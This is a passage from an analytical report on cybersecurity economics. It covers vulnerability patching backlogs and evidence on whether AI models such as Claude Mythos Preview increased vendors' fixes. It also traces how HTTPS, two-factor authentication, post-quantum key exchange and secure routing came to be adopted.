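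Organisations are especially slow to patch network equipment, since restarting a router can disconnect everything behind it. Qualys found that they took a median of 232 days to close one flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software on many of its routers and switches, and 231 days to close one in F5's traffic-management devices. If a device's maker no longer issues updates, the owner can only replace the device, isolate it from the rest of the network or accept the risk.

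In the 2025 records, the share of instances still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. About 47 million instances remained open, and work on them had almost stopped. Qualys attributes this backlog to old system designs, unclear ownership, systems too critical to interrupt, restricted change windows and too little automation.

### How many intrusions use a flaw that already had a patch

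Installing patches faster can only prevent attacks that exploit flaws with an available patch. Excluding breaches caused by mistakes or insiders' misuse, 31% of those Verizon examined for the year to October 2025 began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. In the later year, 16% began with phishing and 13% with the abuse of stolen or guessed credentials. Some of the increase in exploitation may come from a change in the sample, since Verizon had become better at collecting data in bulk on large public extortion and espionage campaigns.

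The incident-response company Mandiant found a similar share in its 2025 report. Exploitation began 33% of the intrusions whose starting point investigators could identify (cited in Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*).

Those percentages mix zero-days with flaws that had patches, so installing existing patches could have stopped at most about a third of cases at the point of entry. Verizon offers indirect evidence that old flaws matter a great deal. Of the 991 KEV vulnerabilities with recorded exploitation over 12 months, attackers tried nearly half on an average of 96% of days. About 80% of this group had received their CVE records before 2024, so defenders had had about two years to patch them. However, this counts vulnerabilities under attack, and attackers may try an old flaw often but rarely succeed.

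Evidence on when attackers first exploit a vulnerability looks very different. Of the 52 vulnerabilities for which Qualys had complete timelines, attackers exploited 26 before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. The sample probably over-represents famous cases. Pesoli and colleagues also cite Google's count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025.

Both patterns can hold because a flaw may start as a zero-day and remain useful to attackers for years. Attackers first used the Cisco flaw 30 days before its disclosure, but the average affected instance stayed vulnerable for another 263 days afterwards, so most of the time in which an attacker could have used it came after disclosure. Most of the breaches in Verizon's 31% probably used flaws with an available patch, but none of these counts establishes the proportion.

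Premise 2 fails for true zero-days, because defenders would have had a patch to install only if somebody had found the flaw earlier. For the rest, installing patches would help less than the share of breaches suggests. As Pesoli and colleagues note, attackers switch between routes, and some who found every known flaw closed would try stolen passwords instead.

### A lag, a capacity limit and a remainder

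Verizon and Qualys both interpret the patching figures as a shortage of capacity, and *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, likewise describes remediation productivity as stagnant. But when each vulnerability is counted once for every machine it affects, patching looks more like it is lagging behind a growing workload than stuck at a fixed limit. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of these instances rose by 78% and the number closed rose by 68%, whereas a workforce at a fixed limit would have closed no more than before. Over all four years, closures grew nearly eightfold, slightly faster than instances. Qualys attributes part of that growth to a larger set of organisations, although Verizon found that the number of organisations changed little from year to year. A plausible explanation for the growth is that patch-management software can send a patch to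 10,000 laptops with little more effort than to ten.

The result is different when a vulnerability counts as fixed only once it is fixed across the whole organisation. The median organisation had 11 KEV vulnerabilities in 2024 and 16 in 2025, while the share fully remediated fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying the median by the share gives about 4.2 fully remediated vulnerabilities in each year. This estimate is rough, because large organisations weigh more heavily in the percentages than in the medians. But it suggests that a typical organisation fully remediated about as many vulnerabilities in 2025 as in 2024, despite having almost 50% more to deal with. This pattern is consistent with a limit on how many vulnerabilities an organisation can remediate in a year.

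Software probably handles most machines, and its output grows with the number of patches. People handle the exceptions, such as a server that needs a special test, a laptop that never connects or a router that staff are afraid to restart, and their output grows much less, if at all. One bad year can't prove this, especially since the share of instances still open at day 28 fell from 44.6% to 27.0% over the previous two years, while the load more than quadrupled.

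That improvement also weakens a stronger claim by Abbasi of Qualys, which sells an automated alternative, that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap. Verizon suggests more tentatively that the data may have revealed a "speed of light" for patching, because 60% to 70% of instances remain open after a week whatever the volume. But a lag would produce that pattern, in which the share hardly changes while the load grows eightfold. Chrome's silent updates also showed in 2009 that the limit does not apply to all patching.

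The harm from a delay to frontier AI therefore varies from machine to machine. The delay postpones protection for a laptop that gets its patches routinely. It does almost no harm on the roughly 9% of instances where work has nearly stopped. For the exceptions that people handle by hand, the harm depends on whether the new findings would be more dangerous than those already waiting.

These proportions may already be out of date. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The heavier workload that organisations struggled with in 2025 had other causes, and the data can't show whether routine patching would keep up with a much larger number of vulnerabilities.

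## What happened when AI found many more flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. The programme, Project Glasswing, had twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations at launch and about 150 more in June, without naming them, but did not release the model to the public.

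Glasswing is the most direct test so far of premise 2. If these companies had already been fixing flaws as fast as they could, finding more would have lengthened their backlogs and left the number of fixes about the same. Public CVE records are a good guide to how many flaws were fixed, because a company usually publishes the record for a flaw in its own product together with the patch.

### The companies with access

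Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models throughout, so none of them could join. The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it over the same months. The remainder measures the effect of access, provided that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. As an equation:

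log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is how many vulnerabilities in a firm's products became public in a given month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes changes common to all of them.

Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have without it. That is about 36 more per firm per month, compared with an average of 29 before the launch. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, so the increase was not limited to minor ones.

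By Mosk's counts, the Glasswing firms together had about 340 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 1,900 a month from June to September. Microsoft and Google account for roughly 70% of that increase. The 120% estimate is lower than the unadjusted growth because it weights every firm equally and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms.

The median time from reserving a CVE number to publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the companies weren't simply clearing out flaws they had known about for months. A company reserves a number once it has confirmed a flaw. Some companies may wait until the patch is ready, but a mass release of old reports would have made the interval longer.

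Vendors could have issued more fixes but taken longer over each one. To check this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates of each report and fix. The central estimate is that Glasswing firms became about 28% faster at fixing flaws, relative to other vendors. The margin of error is wide, but it excludes a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, also had more fixes to pass on, but their median time to do so stayed at one day.

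This is evidence against premise 2 at the stage where vendors write and release patches. These companies either had spare capacity or found some when the new flaws were reported.

Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, seem to have responded by searching elsewhere. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the fall may reflect a trend that began earlier, but the shift suggests that the programme led to more reports for companies outside it.

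### How far to trust the comparison

The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. Even the 27 best known averaged only five vulnerabilities a month before the launch, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of the group's total. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. These rules would distort the result only if they changed, and Mosk found no sign that they did in 2026. But VulDB, an independent body that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 of them in April and only 18 in July, which makes the Glasswing firms' growth look larger by comparison. The monthly total of Chinese vulnerabilities still rose from 157 before the launch to 193 after it.

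Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. He estimated a β of 0.339, or an increase of about 40%, which was only weakly distinguishable from zero in one of his two statistical tests. Timing probably explains part of the gap between 40% and 120%. The second comparison stops in May, before the programme expanded, and the effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months.

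Some of the 26 firms may already have had Mythos, since nobody outside Anthropic knows which 40 organisations joined at the launch. Oracle's count rose from 28 vulnerabilities a month to 67 in April and May, and then to more than 700. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites Oracle's faster fixing among the early results. If Oracle or others had access, the estimate of 40% is too low.

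Chinese firms also lacked access to Anthropic's ordinary models. Mosk therefore added a separate term for the months since February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public. The estimated effect of Mythos then fell to 0.486, or about a 63% increase in disclosures. Access to Mythos clearly seems to have raised disclosures, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The comparison is useful for studying delay because the Chinese firms did have AI. The UK's AI Security Institute judged the two leading Chinese models of the period to be about as good at cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. So Mosk measured roughly what a company loses by being some months behind the best model, which is closer to the effect of a delay than a comparison with no AI would be.

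Selection is a bigger problem, because Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software companies, which have the staff to act on what a model finds. A rise that had begun before the launch would also look like an effect of access, but Mosk found no effect when he tested a start date one year earlier, and no single firm accounts for the result. These checks support the estimate for the 13 firms, but they don't show that a company with only a few programmers would have done as well.

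### Whether the extra fixes stopped attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure, fell by about 70%, or about 60% relative to the large firms outside China.

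The number of exploited vulnerabilities was about 6.5 a month both before and after the launch, counting those exploited within three months, so the fall in these percentages doesn't necessarily mean that defenders did better. Suppose attackers exploit five of the 350 flaws that a group of companies publishes in a month. If the companies then publish another 350 that no attacker is using, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.7%, but attackers still exploit five. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as only suggestive.

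An effect on the number of attacks could take longer to appear. Before Mythos was available to anyone, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026. The Glasswing firms also have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so a few months of data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

The study's main limit is that it does not observe whether users installed the vendors' patches. Mosk's results show that AI can help large vendors produce more patches, but they do not measure how much those patches improve defense.

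### Vendors, volunteers and the channel between them

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that is not yet peer-reviewed, covers a much wider range of software. In the first ten months of 2026, 89,749 new CVE records appeared, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool, so the true share is probably higher.

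Despite this surge, the time vendors took to fix reported flaws hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 ZDI cases, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure comes from 28 cases over six weeks. In 2026, Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported, about as long as before, and only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

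This agrees with Mosk, but the two studies are not independent, since both use ZDI's records to measure vendors' speed. Those records may also make vendors look faster than they usually are. ZDI gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and a median just below that suggests that many vendors time their fixes to meet the deadline. A company could do so while taking longer to fix flaws it found itself. The times also exclude unfixed flaws, so Sistany's objection to medians applies here too.

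The share of reports that lead to a fix varies much more than the time. Lbath and colleagues grouped bug-finding programmes by how their reports reach the owner of the code:

| Channel | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing built into the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Curated reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
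| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |

Google runs OSS-Fuzz, which automatically tests open-source projects; Project Zero, a team of human researchers; and Big Sleep, an AI agent. Syzbot automatically tests the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its reports date from before AI models were finding many flaws, so low fix rates for bulk reports are not a product of AI.

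Lbath and colleagues warn that the channel may not explain the differences, because the programmes also differ in what they test and in the severity, validity and age of their reports. Anthropic's figures include reports that maintainers had only just received, whereas Project Zero's reports were months or years old.

### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Besides giving Mythos to partners, Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. Those for 22 May survive in a mailing-list message, Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and can be set beside those for 2 November:

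| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In just over five months, maintainers received almost 3,500 new reports and fixed about 530 flaws. Reports without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

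In May, Anthropic argued that the number of patches was low partly because the programme was new. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and most reports were more recent than that. By November, the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all been known to maintainers for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic may miss patches that projects release without an announcement.

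Another queue forms before the reports go out. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any triage. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 94% to be real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to a maintainer.

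Some of the waiting is deliberate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking a project's agreement on a sustainable pace before sending it many reports.

For these projects, premise 2 looks right. At the recent rate of about 100 fixes a month, the unfixed reports alone would take nearly four years to clear. Maintainers could have made about as many fixes even if Anthropic had found nothing new for a year.

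Maintainers might have made less valuable fixes, though, because they do seem to prioritize serious flaws. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. The two sets of May figures imply that they had patched only 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. The severe flaws had more often gone through outside review, so better reports may explain part of the difference. But Anthropic also had a backlog of another 827 flaws rated high or critical, which it or its reviewers had confirmed but it had not yet reported to maintainers. A short pause in discovery would have let it report these first.

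### When the finder is also the fixer

Mosk's vendors seem to have turned findings into patches without much trouble, while most of Anthropic's reports to outsiders remain unfixed. Lbath and colleagues favour the explanation that AI discovery helps most "where the fix is made". A company that scans its own code already knows how the program should behave. It can decide for itself whether a finding matters, assign a programmer and choose the release date. An outside finder has to reproduce the flaw and write it up. A maintainer, who may be a volunteer with another job, then has to read the report, check it and find time to fix the flaw.

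Several other figures fit this explanation. CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times between 2025 and 2026. Records from third parties, which had been growing faster since 2022, rose 1.6 times. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the contrast with open-source software largely to those customers fixing their own code. Anthropic sells the tool they used, and it did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were.

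Money could instead explain the difference, because the companies that scanned their own code are mostly rich and the outside maintainers mostly are not. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, was also a launch partner, but its monthly count of vulnerabilities rose only from 9 before the launch to 13 in April and May, then fell back to about 10. This is only one organisation, and its result fits either explanation.

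The curated programmes suggest that one organisation can find flaws and another can fix them. Project Zero and Big Sleep sent at most hundreds of reports, and outsiders fixed more than 90% of them. OSS-Fuzz sent tens of thousands, and maintainers fixed 71% within 90 days because, on this account, the tests were already part of how they worked. These rates suggest an outside finder can succeed either by sending few, well-prepared reports or by fitting into the maintainers' routine. Neither approach removes the limit on how many flaws a volunteer can fix in a week.

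Even large vendors may have a backlog of findings they haven't published. Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month or so, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month from 13 firms. The two counts cover different groups, and many of the spring findings probably appeared in the much larger releases of the summer. But nobody outside these companies knows how many remain unpublished. If many do, Mosk has underestimated how much AI increased discovery, and the capacity to fix flaws may limit large vendors after all.

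A delay would therefore do the most harm to code whose owner can run the newest model and act on the results, and much less to projects that depend on volunteers. The two kinds of code often end up in the same product. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker imitate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but every manufacturer that built the library into a device also has to pass the patch on.

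### Whether one flaw fewer makes a difference

In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. If a program contains very many flaws, an attacker who would have used one can probably find another. Fixing a single flaw then achieves little, and publishing it helps attackers find it on machines that have not yet been patched.

How much a defender gains by removing half of a program's flaws depends on how many there are. In a simple model, an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, and needs only one. With n flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.99^n. If a program has 20 flaws, that chance is 18%, and removing half of them lowers it to 10%. If it has 1,000 flaws, success is almost certain, and removing half still leaves a 99.3% chance. The defender would have to remove 950 of the 1,000 to lower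 the chance to about 40%.

In a program with so many flaws, safety barely improves with the first few hundred fixes and improves a great deal with the last few hundred. This may be one reason Mosk found many more fixes but no fewer exploited flaws. A delay early in such a clean-up would therefore do little immediate harm, but flaws would take longer to become scarce.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether searching for flaws ever makes them scarce. According to Lbath and colleagues, Rescorla found no clear evidence that flaws were running out in mature software, but a later study found that they declined in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system, after years of work. The 2026 records show no sign of flaws running out so far. In the limited part of software where bugs' ages are known, finders reported severe bugs at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often from July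 to October as in 2025.

The model's weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders search independently. That was reasonable when people did the searching. In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. But two parties that run similar AI models on the same code may well find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck noticed that some projects had apparently released patches before Anthropic reported the flaws to them. It also noticed that AISLE, an AI security company, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. These cases show that overlap happens but not how often, and nobody has published a new rediscovery rate.

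Each fix helps more when defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws. The flaws that matter are the ones attackers' tools can find, and these are far fewer than the total. A defender who fixed every flaw a given model could find would be fairly safe from attackers using the same model, even if many other flaws remained.

Each better model seems to uncover many flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, although it may also have searched harder the second time. Without Mythos, most of the 271 would probably have stayed in Firefox for longer. How much harm that would have done depends on whether attackers would have got a comparable model before Mozilla did.

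## How HTTPS and two-factor authentication spread

HTTPS and two-factor authentication show how a single defence spreads over decades, which patching records can't do because most patches matter for only a few years. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Both worked for many years while few people used them, and then spread quickly.

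### Two slow decades of HTTPS

Browsers originally fetched every page over plain HTTP, which lets anyone who controls part of the network, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, read the page or alter it on the way. HTTPS prevents both and lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. The site has to present a certificate in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to the owner of its address.

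Netscape, then the leading browser maker, released the encryption protocol behind HTTPS in 1995. Shops and banks used it for payments, but according to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, web traffic travelled unencrypted for most of the internet's history. Site owners had to buy a certificate, install it and renew it before it expired. The security researcher Helme recalls that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blames the delay on technical complexity and poor economic incentives. Owners paid for HTTPS and did the work, while much of the benefit went to visitors, who seldom noticed whether a site used it.

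The rise came in the 2010s, after the public learned how widely others were reading and altering web traffic:

| Share using HTTPS | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic at one network link in Japan | about 20% (January 2014) | about 40% (January 2017) |
| 100 top sites, by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
| A million sites, available at all | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
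| The same million sites, by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
| Requests to Cloudflare, including bots | 94.0% (third quarter of 2025) | 95.1% (third quarter of 2026) |

The first four rows come from Felt and colleagues, and the Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) and covers traffic to Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites.

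Each row measures something different, and even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends on people's browsing habits. Felt and colleagues give the example of a person who opens nine unencrypted search results in new tabs from a single encrypted Google page, so 10% of that person's page loads use HTTPS. For someone who visits the same nine sites but returns to Google after each one, the share is 50%.

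Felt and colleagues attribute adoption by large sites to public demand and to browser features that work only over HTTPS. For small sites, they credit publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which began to support HTTPS, and Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service that opened to the public in December 2015. With Let's Encrypt, a program on the site's server proves that the owner controls the address, then fetches the certificate and renews it. This removed the price of a certificate and most of the effort of getting and renewing one. By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

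Sites that stayed on HTTP also began to face disadvantages. Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people about entering passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. The digital-rights group EFF (2017) put HTTPS at about half of internet traffic that February and 66% of page loads by the end of the year. A White House policy required US government sites to switch, and 18F (2017), a government technology team, credits the policy with taking HTTPS from a clear minority to a clear majority of executive-branch domains.

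None of this required better encryption. Let's Encrypt needed new software, but that software only made an existing defence easier to install.

These changes overlapped, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. The HTTPS share of Chrome page loads was already growing in 2014, before Let's Encrypt opened. Google and Facebook could also easily afford certificates, and Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most page views were protected by a minority of popular sites. The growth in page loads over HTTPS therefore mostly reflects decisions by a fairly small number of companies, while the effect of free certificates should appear mainly among small sites. The same tools also gave different results in different countries. In February 2017, HTTPS made up 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States but only 36% in Japan, and Felt and colleagues could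 not explain the difference.

### The last few per cent

The share of Chrome traffic using HTTPS hardly changed after about 2020. Some of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificates for these addresses are hard to get because thousands of routers use the same address and no single person owns it. Excluding private addresses, the 2025 HTTPS share on Windows is 98% instead of 95%.

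Many of the other sites could have moved to HTTPS but hadn't tried. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads, and judged that for many of them the change was not especially hard but had "not received attention". Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, so neither the visitors nor, perhaps, the owners noticed. An attacker needs only one such page load to send a visitor somewhere else, so a 95% HTTPS share gives a user less than 95% of the protection.

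Since 2022, Chrome has offered a setting that asks users for permission before opening a site without HTTPS. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that Google had turned the setting on by default for all users, though only for public sites. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more.

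Google could not sensibly have introduced these warnings in 2015, when more than half of page loads were still unencrypted. Most people would have seen warnings all day and learned to click through them. A single company could push the remaining sites to adopt HTTPS only because most sites already had.

### Two-factor authentication when people have to choose it

A second factor protects an account even if an attacker has stolen or guessed its password, which was how 13% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report began. For years, companies made it optional. In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. At GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the figure was 16.5% of active users in May 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). At npm, GitHub's library of packages for JavaScript programmers,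 it was 6.44%. These users are technically skilled and have an obvious reason to protect their accounts, because an attacker who takes over a popular package can reach everyone who installs it.

GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication in March 2023, one group of users at a time. McKay (2023) reported that selected users had 45 days to set it up, and after that they encountered the requirement whenever they tried to log in. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors the company selected in 2023 enrolled.

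That 95% covers only the people GitHub chose, starting with those who could do the most damage if an attacker took over their accounts. Among all active contributors, use of a second factor rose by 54%. If it rose from about 16.5%, the 2022 share, only about a quarter of active contributors used a second factor afterwards. The true share is probably higher, because more people may have enrolled voluntarily before the requirement began.

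Millions of people had to enroll in two-factor authentication, but GitHub made it easier for them. The company first spent about a year on research and design. Four weeks after people enrolled, it asked them to check that their second factor worked, and a quarter of users then fixed a problem, either a mistake or a lost device. Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, although many more people were using it.

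Google began turning on two-factor authentication for users without waiting for them to choose it. In 2021 it announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that it would automatically enrol 150 million more people by the end of the year and require two million YouTube creators to enrol. Most people confirm a login by tapping a prompt on a phone they already own. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had met both targets and that attackers had compromised 50% fewer accounts "among those users".

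This is the best evidence that compulsory or automatic enrolment prevented harm, but it has weaknesses. 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing these accounts with "those not enrolled", so the 50% reduction may partly reflect differences between the two groups. For example, if Google started with people who had registered a recovery phone number, they may already have been more careful. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* also noted that Google didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised. GitHub's results cover enrolment and support requests but not account takeovers.

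The second factor already existed in both cases, but the spread of smartphones helped because companies no longer had to send each user a device that generates codes. Requiring a second factor for every Google user in 2005 would have been far more expensive.

Passkeys do involve a new capability. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on a person's device and works only with the site that created it, so a fake site can't trick anyone into typing it in. GitHub introduced passkeys in July 2023. By that November, its users were logging in with them more often than with older security keys based on the same standard, and by April 2024 they had registered nearly 1.4 million. In May 2025, Microsoft stopped asking people opening new personal accounts to create a password. But a passkey adds little protection while the site still accepts a password or a text message instead, as many sites do.

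### Post-quantum encryption

When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it agrees on a secret key with the server. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could work out that key from a recording of the exchange. An attacker can therefore store encrypted traffic now and hope to read it in ten years. Post-quantum key exchange relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer can't solve. Cryptographers did have to invent this defence, and they submitted 82 designs to a competition that NIST opened in 2016. The agency published the first final standards in August 2024.

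Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) traces how post-quantum key exchange spread. The company switched it on for almost all its customers' websites in October 2022, but a connection uses it only if the browser supports it too. In early 2024, only 1.8% of visitors' connections used it. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024, before the standard was final. Firefox followed in November, and Apple in October 2025. By the end of that month, it protected more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare, and by April 2026 it protected over 65% (Cloudflare, 2026). Users got it through routine software updates, and most probably don't know they have it.

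Faulty equipment delayed even this quick rise. Cloudflare estimates that without it, Chrome would probably have started about five years earlier. The new keys make the browser's opening message too long for a single network packet, and some firewalls and other devices between browsers and servers had been built on the assumption that it would fit. Google had to contact the makers of these products one by one. The delay did have some benefit. In 2018, Google and Cloudflare had tried out two designs, and in 2022 cryptographers completely broke one of them. The trial used each design together with the older method, so adopting the broken one would have left users no less safe than before, but without the added protection they thought they had.

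Adoption was much slower on the customers' side. Cloudflare usually sits between visitors and the customer's own machine, the origin server, and the connection between Cloudflare and that server needs its own key exchange. The share of origin servers that supported the post-quantum method rose from 0.5% in 2023 to only 3.7% in October 2025. Cloudflare says this is because "many more people have to do something to make that number move up".

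By September 2026 the figure was 12.8%, according to Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit in *Automatic Key Exchange*. Recent versions of common server software support the post-quantum method by default, so some owners get it without choosing it. Cloudflare also now tests each origin server every day and uses the method wherever it works, though this can't help owners whose server software lacks it. Of the well over a million domains Cloudflare had assessed by then, about 33% had switched without any action by their owners.

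Post-quantum certificates would stop an attacker with a quantum computer from impersonating a website, but in October 2025 no public website used one. Issuers need new hardware and audits, browser makers have to agree on rules, and site owners have to keep an old certificate for visitors with old browsers. Cloudflare expects the change to take organisations years, because they also have to replace every password and access token that the old system may have exposed.

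### Secure routing

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a network announces addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, it can receive traffic meant for them. RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure), a system standardised in 2012, lets the holder of addresses sign a record of which network may announce them, so that other networks can reject false announcements. PPC Land, citing Cloudflare's data, reports that 53.9% of routes for IPv4, the older and still more common type of address, had a valid record at the end of 2025, only 3.9 percentage points more than a year earlier.

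A signed record protects an address holder only if other networks check it, and networks that check records mostly protect other people's addresses. No intermediary, such as a browser maker or login page operator, can force both groups to act.

### Comparing the speeds

Adoption curves tend to be steepest in the middle, so a gain in percentage points flatters a defence that is half adopted and makes one that has just started look slow. The odds, meaning the share that has the defence divided by the share that doesn't, allow a fairer comparison. On the logistic curve, the standard S-shape for modelling adoption, the odds multiply by the same factor every year. The figures above give these factors:

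| | From | To | Growth in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key exchange, human traffic | 1.8% (early 2024) | 50% (October 2025) | about 10-fold |
| Post-quantum key exchange, origin servers | 3.7% (October 2025) | 12.8% (September 2026) | about 4-fold |
| HTTPS, Chrome page loads | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) | 2- to 3-fold |
| HTTPS available, a million sites | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | 1.7-fold |
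| Signed IPv4 routes | 50.0% (end of 2024) | 53.9% (end of 2025) | 1.2-fold |

If each technology's factor stayed constant, going from 10% to 90% adoption would take about two years for post-quantum encryption in browsers, four to six for HTTPS page loads and 28 for signed routes. The 28-year estimate is based on a single year's change, but signed routes are spreading slowly at the stage when an adoption curve should be steepest.

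Adoption was fastest where a few browser makers could act for everyone and slowest where thousands of networks each had to decide, which fits the idea that speed depends on how many parties have to act. The origin servers complicate this idea because they have as many owners as before, yet their odds of adoption recently grew faster than those of HTTPS did during its steepest rise. Some of the growth may come from better detection, since Cloudflare's tests found thousands of servers whose support had not shown up in ordinary traffic. The rest probably comes from new defaults in shared server software, which meant that fewer owners had to decide for themselves.

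Getting many parties to act is also easier when one company controls something they all need. Each GitHub user had to set up a second factor personally, and nearly all of those GitHub selected did so, because they would otherwise have had trouble using their accounts.

### Lags that ended on a particular date

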